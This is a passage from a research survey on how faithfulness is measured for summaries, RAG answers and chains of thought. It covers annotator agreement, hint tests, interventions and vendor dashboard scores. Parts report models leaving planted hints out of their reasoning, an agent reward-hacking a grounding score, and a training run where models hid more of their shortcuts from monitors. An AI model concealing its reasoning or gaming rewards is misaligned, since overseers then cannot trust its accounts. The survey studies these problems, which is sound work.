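They conclude that people accept a summary when most of it is faithful. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern. Suppose annotators apply the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but overlook each unsupported sentence half the time. A summary with one such sentence will pass half the time, and a summary with three will pass one time in eight. Their labels would then depend on the number of errors, as they would if annotators were judging the average faithfulness of the sentences.

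Other cases look more like simple mistakes. Another sentence about the same golf tournament says that Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one. According to the article, the record was for the five holes-in-one that all the players combined made that day. Of four FaithBench annotators, two called the sentence questionable and one called it benign. Ding, Luo and colleagues relabelled it as fabricated, which seems right and can be checked against the article without any knowledge of golf.

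Even when all annotators agree, their label may be wrong. In FaithBench, one article says the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and its summary calls it the 2014 prize. The annotators all accepted this, although a reader would need outside knowledge to work out the year.

### Whether to resolve disagreement or report it

Discussion works well against carelessness, because annotators who overlooked an error will usually recognise it when someone points it out. Clearer instructions can reduce differences in strictness, and labelling each sentence separately would help with both problems. But if a sentence has two reasonable readings, or depends on knowledge that only some readers have, a single agreed label hides that fact, which users may need to know.

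*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) cites Plank's argument that researchers should model variation in human labels instead of suppressing it. It also cites evidence that ignoring disagreement can make a classifier look much better than it is.

The FaithBench results show how much the choice of definition can matter. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that contain a hallucination under three definitions, and the model's rank among the ten tested (first is best).

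| What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 39.3% (1st) | 44.3% (2nd) | 49.2% (4th) |
| Unwanted or questionable | 52.5% (1st) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (5th) |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 65.6% (joint 2nd) | 62.3% (1st) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth to joint seventh because many of its summaries contained additions that the annotators considered benign. Someone who wants a readable news summary might welcome these additions, but a doctor who needs to know what a patient's record contains might not. A single rate would have to either include benign additions or exclude them for all readers.

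Koupaee and colleagues prefer to identify ambiguous sentences first and evaluate only the rest. When they did this, automatic checkers agreed better with people. This is a fairer way to test a checker, but it is less suitable for testing a system that writes summaries, because the system would not be penalized for sentences that could mislead half its readers. Reporting the share of ambiguous sentences separately would solve this problem.

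### The argument that people cannot judge reasoning faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of reasoning faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but if they understood the model well enough to tell whether the explanation was accurate, they wouldn't need it. For similar reasons, people can't provide labels for training or testing. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using correct answers provided by people, because these reflect what people think the model should do.

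The argument is convincing for explanations that read well. In the juggler puzzle, for example, a reader can't tell from correct arithmetic whether the model calculated the answer or remembered it.

An explanation is less convincing when it has visible faults. If the written steps lead to 4 and the model answers 7, a reader can tell that the steps don't fully account for the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, asked people whether each answer was consistent with the model's own reasoning. They agreed strongly with one another across 600 examples. But they were comparing two visible texts, as people do when they check whether a source supports a claim. An inconsistency is evidence against reasoning faithfulness, while consistency is only weak evidence for it, because a rationalisation normally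 fits its answer too.

### Expert labels for chains of thought

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to provide the labels that Jacovi and Goldberg considered impossible. They collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful in three rounds:

1. They worked independently, recording their confidence and the steps they objected to.
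2. They discussed cases of disagreement or low confidence.
3. They checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't resolve.

The final kappas were between 0.81 and 0.97, higher than any of the figures for source support. But the experts had discussed the difficult cases and removed the ones they still disagreed on, so high agreement was almost certain.

The larger problem is that people agreed about "observable signals", which Shen and colleagues use because they accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning. The most common signal was a skipped step, at 24%, followed by a selective explanation, at 20%. A skipped step is a fault in an argument, but the model might also have skipped it when computing the answer, in which case the chain of thought would describe the computation accurately. Conversely, a model that had memorized the answer to the juggler puzzle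 could write out every step and be labeled "faithful". Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the signals match what happens inside the model.

*SpatialChain* (2026), in which six annotators scored reasoning about images, calls faithfulness "an intrinsically subjective judgment" and treats agreement between people as the upper limit on how well any rater can do. That is reasonable for judging whether a reasoning chain fits an image that everyone can see. But whether the chain reports what the model did is a fact about the model that all six annotators could get wrong.

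An audit of the FaithCoT-Bench labels suggests that they partly reflect whether the answer was right. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, counted the labels in a public release from May 2026:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

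Wrong answers account for 69% of the unfaithful labels, perhaps because models rationalise more when they are wrong. But Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see which answers were correct, and an expert who knows an answer is wrong may look harder for faults in the reasoning. The counts don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The labels also changed between releases. In the original paper's counts, only 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers. The later release has 120 more labelled chains, yet the number of unfaithful chains with correct answers fell from 185 to 107. At least 78 of the original 185 must have been relabelled or removed, which is a lot for labels with such high kappas.

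Language models that act as judges predict the experts' labels better than other methods, and one reached an AUROC of 0.78 in the audit. We would expect this if the labels describe features of the text, which the judge and the experts both read. The agreement doesn't show that either has identified the model's reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) nevertheless treats the labels as ground truth when scoring a detector that examines a model's internal computation, so the detector is measured against the judgments of people who saw only the text.

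### Labels made by intervention

Researchers can avoid human judgement by creating cases where they know something about what caused an answer. Zaman and Srivastava do this by altering what a model believes, so that an explanation fits one altered model but not the other. They point out that random text would be a poor example of an unfaithful explanation because it isn't a meaningful explanation.

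When a model got a question wrong, Angdembay and colleagues asked it again with a hint like "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer and its reasoning never mentioned the hint, which gave them 185 reasoning chains from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen2.5-7B. In one of these chains, the model's derivation of the suggested answer looks just like ordinary reasoning, so an annotator would have had no reason to object to it.

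These labels show only that a model's answer changed after the hint, not that the hint caused the change. The models' answers varied from one attempt to the next, and they solved 59% of the questions on a further attempt without the hint. In many cases, then, the model might have switched to the correct answer anyway.

Angdembay and colleagues also tested whether hint-based and expert labels identify the same thing. They trained classifiers to recognise the hinted chains from a model's activations, then applied them to the experts' cases. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.62 on wrong answers and 0.56 on correct answers, though the second figure could be due to chance. For Qwen, they found no connection. Classifiers trained on chains that a model had written to justify a given answer did not transfer to the experts' cases for either model. The two kinds of label therefore overlap weakly at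 best. Sun warns that both kinds are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise to others.

### A blind check on where answers came from

Abbas and colleagues edited retrieved passages to produce labels, then compared those labels with human judgement. Where an answer came from is a question about the model's process, but the edit leaves evidence in the text that a reader can use.

Three graduate students, none of them an author of the paper, each judged the same 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. They saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the automatic label or which value was in dispute. Pairs of students agreed on 75% to 81% of the answers, with kappas between 0.49 and 0.60. These kappas are close to the 0.39 to 0.55 that CH-Wang and colleagues found for independent judgements of source support, although the tasks and the mix of labels differed.

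Individual annotators agreed with the automatic labels about as well as they agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.64. Their majority verdict agreed with the labels slightly better, with a kappa of 0.66. Abbas and colleagues take this as support for the labels, but a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so any reasonably accurate label should agree with it better than with a single annotator.

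The majority of annotators disagreed with the automatic label on 20 answers. In 18 of these, the answer was labeled as coming from the passages, but the annotators attributed it to memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that annotators took a plainly false answer for the model's own error, even when the model had copied it accurately from the passage. The annotators' idea of a good answer influenced their view of where it came from, which is the kind of mistake that Jacovi and Goldberg's argument predicts.

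However, in 15 of those 18 cases the model answered with the passage's value but objected to it. Such answers draw on both memory and the passages, so the annotators had some reason to label them as memory. A third label might have removed most of the disagreements.

Human judgement also helped check the intervention. An earlier blind round revealed that the passage titles had been left unedited. Annotators in that round disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases, and the titles accounted for 15 of these. Although the annotators couldn't observe how the model had produced its answer, they could see that the text contained a possible source the researchers had overlooked.

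## Whether tests of reasoning faithfulness measure reasoning

Reading an explanation can't show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, so researchers change something and watch how the model responds. They erase part of the input, plant a hint in the prompt, alter the written reasoning, or make the model forget one of its reasoning steps. Each test makes a different assumption about how a model responds when its explanation is faithful.

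### Erasing part of the input

The simplest test suits highlight explanations, which pick out the words that mattered most to a prediction. Let x be the input, r the highlighted words, x \ r the input without them, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives its original answer y. Two scores are standard:

Comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x \ r)

Sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Suppose a model rates a film review as negative with probability 0.90, and the explanation highlights "terrible". Removing that word lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only that word gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the highlighted text, and low sufficiency, because it depends on little else.

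To train a model to cite sources, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a reward equal to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both scores computed from log-probabilities instead of probabilities.

Erasure has the same weakness here as in tests of where an answer came from. If the review also contains "awful", erasing "terrible" may change nothing, even though the model relied on both words. A review with words missing is also unlike most of the text the model was trained on, so the odd input may account for part of any fall in probability.

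Researchers can test something like sufficiency for a prose explanation by turning it into a new input, since it doesn't pick out input words to erase. If the stated reason was enough for the answer, the model should give the same answer again. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* notes that an early version of this test needed handmade rules for each dataset. That version found up to 14% of explanations unfaithful on one dataset and up to 40% on another, but a different test showed no such gap between the two datasets. The rules may therefore have caused much of the difference.

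### Planting a hint

In the best-known test of whether chains of thought are faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so the test counts the chain of thought as faithful only if it mentions the hint. The test excludes cases in which the model does not switch.

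When Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, models rarely mentioned the hints. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. More recent figures are much higher, but they depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint.

Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* shows this with 12 open reasoning models, run in February and March 2026. The hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to those answers in 10,276 cases. Young then applied three classifiers to the same reasoning chains. The table gives the share of chains each classifier counted as faithful and some of the models' ranks out of 12.

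| How the classifier decides | All 12 models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for 38 set patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 97.5% | 66.5% | 91.6% |
| Runs the same search, then asks three language models about the rest | 82.6% | 98.9% (1st) | 71.9% (9th) | 94.8% (4th) |
| Asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 68.3% (7th) | 81.0% (3rd) | 74.8% (5th) |

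Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last under all three classifiers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranks first or second. But the last two rows rank the Qwen and OLMo models in opposite orders, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different one depending on the classifier.

The disagreement was greatest when the hint was someone's opinion. The second classifier counted 97.3% of those chains as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 of 2,034 cases, only the second classifier found the chain faithful, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The two were applying different standards, which can lead to different judgments of a chain like "The professor suggests B. Checking the options myself, B fits best." This chain mentions the hint but presents the answer as the result of an independent check.

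The stricter standard seems closer to reasoning faithfulness. The model had chosen another option before the prompt included the hint, so its claim of an independent check is probably misleading. The looser standard may be enough for someone who only wants an alert that the prompt contained a suggestion. Neither classifier has access to the model's computation, so Claude Sonnet 4 can judge how the chain presents the hint but not how much the hint affected the answer.

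The test also assumes that the model recognised the hint as a hint. Some researchers use black squares to mark the correct answers to a few example questions and the suggested answer to the test question. A model might pick up this pattern without representing it in a form it could report. Its chain of thought would still be an incomplete account of how it reached the answer, but the omission would not be evidence of concealment.

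### Altering the written reasoning

Other tests change the chain of thought itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed cutting the chain short, inserting a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with filler such as "...". If the model relies on its written reasoning, its answer should usually change after each of these edits except the rewording.

In the juggler puzzle, researchers could change "8 golf balls" to "10 golf balls" in the model's chain and let the model finish. A model that relies on the chain should answer 5, because half of 10 is 5. If it still answers 4, researchers would count the chain as unfaithful. But the model may have reread the puzzle and corrected the mistake, and its original chain could still have been an accurate account of how it first reached 4.

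Questions that are too easy cause a similar problem. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency* points out that chains of thought only slightly improved accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. If a model can answer without the chain, removing it will change little, whether or not the model was using it. The same difficulty arises when an answer is in both the passages and the model's memory.

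A newer method, from Tutek and colleagues in 2025, changes the model's parameters instead of the text. It splits the chain into steps and trains the model to forget the content of one step, with a constraint that limits damage to everything else. It then asks the question again without any chain. The chain passes if forgetting at least one step changes the answer:

Faithful if y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for some step i

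Here y is the model's original answer and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is its answer after forgetting step i. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought.

For the juggler puzzle, making the model forget that half of 16 is 8 should disrupt the answer if the model calculates it, but perhaps not if it has memorised the answer. This tests the computation more directly than the other tests do. However, a chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer, which favours long chains. If each round of forgetting had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-step chain would pass 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if none of its steps mattered. The method also can't detect influences that the chain leaves out, because it only removes content that the chain states.

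### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most of these tests measure what they call self-consistency, not faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the model's internal process, but the tests check only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other after a change to the text. In their view, a faithful model must be self-consistent, but a model could also be self-consistent without being faithful if it produced answers and explanations by separate processes that happened to agree.

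In a 2023 comparison of the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the verdicts differed widely. The scores are now out of date, but the disagreement shows that the tests can't all be accurate measures of one property, although one of them might be.

The objection is correct about what the tests observe, but self-consistency under intervention is still much more informative than agreement between two finished texts. A checker of source support would give the same score to any model that printed the same answer. A hint test runs the model again under different conditions, so it could distinguish a model that follows hints from professors from one that ignores them. It could not distinguish two models that gave identical responses to every possible prompt but computed them differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do when they compute the same sums. Tests on outputs therefore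 measure a model's behaviour across prompts, which reveals more than a single text but does not fully determine the model's reasoning.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, is meant to get closer to the model's internals. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Scores range from −1 to 1. If the answer to "3! equals what?" depended mostly on "3" but the explanation depended mostly on "!", the score would be low.

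CC-SHAP makes a more detailed comparison and needs no planted hint or mistake. But it estimates each contribution by masking parts of the input and measuring how the output probabilities change, so it also studies the model from outside. Two computations could depend on the same words but use them differently. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this limit and describe CC-SHAP, like the other tests, as a measure of self-consistency.

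### Testing the tests

A direct way to settle which tests work is to try them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava did this with their altered models, such as the two that deny Paris is the capital of France for different reasons. Each test scores two explanations for the same model. One fits the fact that the researchers gave that model, and the other fits the fact they gave its counterpart. The test's "causal diagnosticity" is the share of pairs in which the fitting explanation gets the higher score:

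D = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[F(ε) > F(ε′)]

Z is the set of pairs, F is the test, ε is the explanation that fits the model, and ε′ is the one that doesn't. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A test that scores explanations at random would get about 0.5.

Seven tests, including CC-SHAP and the four ways of altering a chain, were tried on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only pass or fail.

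Part of that last difference may arise because the formula counts ties as failures and graded scores rarely tie. A pass-or-fail test might give both explanations the same verdict in 60 of 100 pairs and favour the right one in 35 of the other 40. Its diagnosticity would be only 0.35, although it was right in seven-eighths of the pairs it distinguished.

The method also works only if each model reasons from the fact it received. The answer "No" to the question about Paris is some evidence of this. In the counting task, an ordinary model and an altered one should both answer 2, so the answer can't show whether the alteration worked. Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations for their main experiments themselves. This ensured that each pair differed in the right way, but it meant that the tests were applied to text the models hadn't produced. A test that does badly on these explanations might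 do better on a model's own reasoning, but its users would need evidence of that.

### Leaving something out

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a later paper presented at ACL in July 2026, argues that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves many influences at once, and a chain of thought has to compress them into a few sentences. A chain that leaves out the hint may still report other parts of the reasoning accurately.

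They first reproduced the usual result. For three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. For two larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, that share was as low as 65% on one dataset. These rates look much worse than Young's, but the models, hints and classifiers all differed.

They then gave the chains that had failed the hint test to two other tests. In the filler test, replacing the chain with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that the forgetting test could evaluate passed it. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse pattern, with more passes on the filler test and fewer on the forgetting test. The chains therefore often affected the answer, though the earlier diagnosticity results, which included the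 filler test, are a reason to be cautious about what a pass means.

Their next argument uses a measure called faithful@k. They generated 128 chains for each hinted question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With black squares, or with a hint in the prompt's metadata, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness, since the model can mention the professor if it gets more attempts.

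That conclusion is too strong. The score rises with k whenever a few chains mention the hint, for whatever reason. If 10 of 100 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%, but 90 of the chains still leave it out. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry about picking favourable chains and reply that the curves differ between hints. But we would also expect near-flat curves if models almost never mention black squares. And a person who reads only one chain sees the hint mentioned at the faithful@1 rate, not the faithful@16 rate.

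The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions adds to the doubt. It agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe a single sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, so a classifier that never reported a mention would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. The language model would also have reported a false mention in roughly one in ten of the chains without one. At that rate, 16 attempts would yield at least one false mention more than 80% of the time. The nearly flat curves for the other two hints show that it reported false mentions much less often there, but such errors could explain part of the rise for the professor hint.

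Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain c, and let x_h and c_h be the prompt and chain with the hint. Then

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

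Suppose the hinted answer has probability 0.10 with the original prompt and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Keeping the original prompt but inserting the new chain raises it to 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains did not mention the hint. With metadata hints, which reveal the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

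So these chains helped to cause the answers, but a chain can do that without being an accurate account of the causes. If the professor's opinion slants the argument towards B, and the argument then leads the model to choose B, a reader of the argument still won't learn about the professor's influence. The hint test also selects cases in which the omitted influence changed the answer, so the omission is important. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the remaining steps false, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. The hint test measures whether a model discloses a known influence, which is one part of reasoning faithfulness.

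### Training a model to pass

If two tests measured the same property, training a model to pass one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). For each question, they generated several chains of thought, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one. They left out hint tests because the results of those tests depend so much on the classifier.

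Most contextual tests alter the written reasoning, while parametric tests alter the model's parameters. Training for a test of one kind improved results on a test of the other kind in more than 80% of cases. Improvement was less common among the four contextual tests that corrupt the written reasoning, even though they are of the same kind. Training for one of these improved results on another in only 96 of 144 cases (67%).

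One reason may be that the contextual tests reward conflicting behaviour. A model scores well on the inserted-mistakes test by changing its answer when the chain changes, but on the rewording test by keeping its answer. Training that makes a model generally more sensitive to its chain could raise its score on the first test while lowering it on the second.

The gains were also small. On one dataset, even training directly for the parametric test raised its score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues read some of the resulting chains and found that parametric training made them state relevant facts more explicitly, while the gains shared across contextual tests mostly came from a better match between the reasoning and the answer. A better match makes the text more consistent, but may or may not bring it closer to the model's computation.

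### Rewarding consistent text

A judge that reads only the chain is cheaper than any of these interventions, and developers can use its verdicts as a reward during training. The search agents that Zhou and colleagues trained show what such a reward measures. Their full version combined three terms:

Reward = R_correct + 0.05 × R_grounded + 0.02 × R_answer

R_correct rewards a final answer that matches the reference. A second model assigns R_grounded, which rewards reasoning that reflects the search results. R_answer rewards an answer whose wording appears in the last block of reasoning.

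Suppose an agent remembers that Jerry Reed played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. It searches, finds a page with the same information, writes "The results show that Jerry Reed played Snowman" and answers "Jerry Reed". It would earn all three rewards, as would an agent that learned the name from the page. Computing the rewards doesn't involve changing anything and rerunning the agent, so this "reasoning faithfulness" is less informative about the model than the self-consistency that Parcalabescu and Frank criticised.

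Even the result of comparing texts depends on the method. For Search-R1, an agent whose training rewarded only correct final answers, the reasoning supported 80.8% of answers on Natural Questions by the word match, but only 58.3% by an entailment model. Zhou and colleagues attributed the gap to the entailment model, which often rejected short answers that did follow from the reasoning, and they kept the word match.

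They also used the same grounding model to train the agents and to evaluate them. This model had agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but those came from an agent that had not trained against it. When they applied the grounding reward from the start of training, the average grounding score was 0.766 and answer accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 0.697 and 44.7% when they introduced the reward later. They describe the first result as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

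The reward could still have changed how the agents reach their answers. An agent writes its answer after its reasoning, so better-grounded reasoning may lead it to rely more on the search results. Researchers could test this by editing those results and checking whether the answer changes to match, as Abbas and colleagues did with retrieved passages.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common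 in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model's use of suspicious words fell much more than its disclosure of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

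This experiment compares the chain with what the model did, which avoids one weakness of judging the chain by itself. If the submitted solution contains a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions, the account is incomplete, however logical a reader finds it. Few explanations can be checked this way. A shortcut is visible in a program's code, but a verdict may not show that the model relied on a postcode.

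Newer models may also make the tests harder to interpret. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

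A model that can answer without its written reasoning will often keep its answer when a test removes or corrupts that reasoning, even if it normally uses it. In hint tests, a model that can control its written reasoning could learn to mention the planted hints without becoming more open about anything else.

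## What dashboards report and what the number is taken to mean

Outside research, people mostly encounter the word "faithfulness" as a score on a dashboard that monitors a RAG system. Almost every such score comes from comparing an answer with the retrieved passages, so it measures whether those passages support the answer. Some organisations describe the score as if it also measured reasoning faithfulness.

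### A catalogue entry that combines both meanings

The clearest case is the "Faithfulness" entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry first gives the standard formula, supported claims divided by all claims. It then justifies the metric as contributing to explainability because it measures whether explanations "accurately reflect the true factors behind model outputs".

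The formula can't measure that, because it uses only two finished texts. The entry's own examples of reliable faithfulness metrics include sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores and tests that perturb the input, all of which require running the model again.

Both passages were still in the entry in January 2026. They aren't the OECD's official view, because outside contributors supply most of the catalogue. In a disclaimer under each entry, the OECD says that it does not vet or endorse the metrics, and in the catalogue's disclosures it adds that it does not independently verify submissions. But in its general description of the catalogue, it says that its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity. The OECD also uses ChatGPT to fill in some fields for automatically imported metrics, including which AI principle a metric serves. That might explain how a paragraph about explanations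 ended up under a formula about claims, but this is a guess.

Other OECD entries suggest careless cataloguing rather than a considered view that the two properties are the same. "Context precision" measures how highly a search ranks relevant passages, but its entry describes it as the model's ability to rely on its input. The entry for the log odds ratio, a general statistic, cites only the Ragas documentation for context precision.

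### Two functions with the same name

IBM's watsonx.governance, a product for monitoring AI systems, includes a faithfulness score for RAG. *Faithfulness evaluation metric*, a documentation page last updated in May 2025, defines the score as how grounded the output is in the context. The page also says the metric shows the most important sentences "that contribute to the model output", but only when fine-tuned models calculate it. A sentence can support an output without having contributed to it, so this description mixes support with influence.

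IBM's *Faithfulness Metric*, the reference page for the product's software library, lists four methods for scoring faithfulness: word overlap, sentence similarity, a judging language model, and Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects risks such as hallucination. In the library's example, the developer supplies the question, the context and the generated text, but not the model that generated it. By the substitution argument, a different model that produced the same text would get the same score.

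The default is word overlap, usually measured as the share of the answer's tokens that also appear in the context. Suppose a guideline reads "The maximum dose is 40 mg for adults and 20 mg for children". The answer "The maximum dose is 20 mg for adults" is wrong, but all eight of its words are in the guideline, so it scores 1.0. The answer "Adults may take no more than 40 mg" is right, but only three of its eight words ("adults", "40" and "mg") match, so it scores 0.375. The library's default lower limit of 0.7 would pass the wrong answer and fail the right one.

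Langfuse recommends word overlap only as a first filter, because it can't distinguish a paraphrase from a fabrication. IBM and Relari, another maker of evaluation software, both offer word overlap under the name "faithfulness". Relari's score can also be based on ROUGE or BLEU, two older measures of shared phrases. The choice of method can affect what users see, because IBM's *Run-time Monitoring* includes faithfulness among the checks that determine whether a system delivers or blocks a response.

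IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), a toolkit for explaining predictions, also has its own faithfulness function. According to AIX360's *Metrics*, this function takes the model itself and the importance that an explanation assigns to each feature of a case. It removes the features one at a time, measures how much each removal affects the model's performance, and calculates the correlation between importance and effect.

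Suppose an explanation of a reoffending score gives an importance of 0.6 to earlier convictions, 0.3 to a missed court date and 0.1 to the defendant's postcode. If removing each factor separately changes the model's output by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation between the stated importances and the changes is about 0.99. If the changes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is about −0.99, because the postcode mattered most and the explanation ranked it last. The watsonx score would be the same in both cases, because the explanation and the case file would contain the same words.

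IBM's *Evaluation metrics* separates the two properties. It lists faithfulness under answer quality, and it lists LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, under explainability. But a bank that used tools from both categories would have two "faithfulness" scores, and its auditors might reasonably expect them to agree.

### Who defines the score correctly

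Most vendors define the faithfulness score correctly. Ragas describes it as the factual consistency of the answer with the given context, and ValidMind, which makes software for testing and documenting models, repeats that definition almost word for word. AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance*, the documentation for Amazon Bedrock, defines it as how well responses avoid hallucination with respect to the retrieved texts. Fiddler's *RAG Faithfulness* and IBM's (2025) post announcing its new metrics give similar definitions. DataRobot warns users that a true answer can still fail if the context doesn't contain it.

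Other companies avoid the word "faithfulness". Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* and Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* both use "groundedness", while Galileo's *Context Adherence* uses "adherence". In Microsoft's example, the context gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, the user asks whether Curie was born in Paris, and the answer "No, Marie Curie is born in Warsaw" gets full marks. Most language models could easily produce this answer from memory, so the score doesn't show whether the model used the context. But the name "groundedness" is less likely than "faithfulness" to suggest that the score describes the model's reasoning.

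The definitions are similar, but the results take different forms:

| Vendor | Name of the score | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Faithfulness | Share of claims, from 0 to 1 |
| Fiddler | Faithfulness | 0 or 1 for the whole response |
| Microsoft | Groundedness | 1 to 5, with 3 or more a pass by default |
| Databricks | Groundedness | Yes or no, with a rationale |

An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim should get 0.9 from the first method and 0 from the second. Neither result is wrong, but a buyer can't compare them.

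Even products that use the same formula can treat the same answer differently. Langfuse tells the judge not to count statements like "I don't know" as claims, and its sample code gives an answer with no claims a score of 1.0. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study of questions that the context only partly covers, found that Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, along with advice and arithmetic on figures from the context. Ragas scored all 20 hand-labelled responses below 1, including the five that the researcher had judged free of unsupported claims. The study doesn't call this a flaw, because Ragas is designed to measure whether a response stays within its context, but a system could score lower for admitting what it doesn't know.

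Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared metrics from Ragas, DeepEval and two other libraries with the scores of two human evaluators. Brabant points out that it is hard to predict how well a metric will suit a particular dataset, and recommends testing the available metrics on the system under development.

A few vendors instead confuse source support with factuality. JumpCloud's *What is a Faithfulness (Grounding) Score?* calls the score a "quantifiable measure of truthfulness". But an answer would score 1.0 if it repeated a false document, such as the one that put the 2024 Olympics on Mars.

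### Scores that claim to show influence

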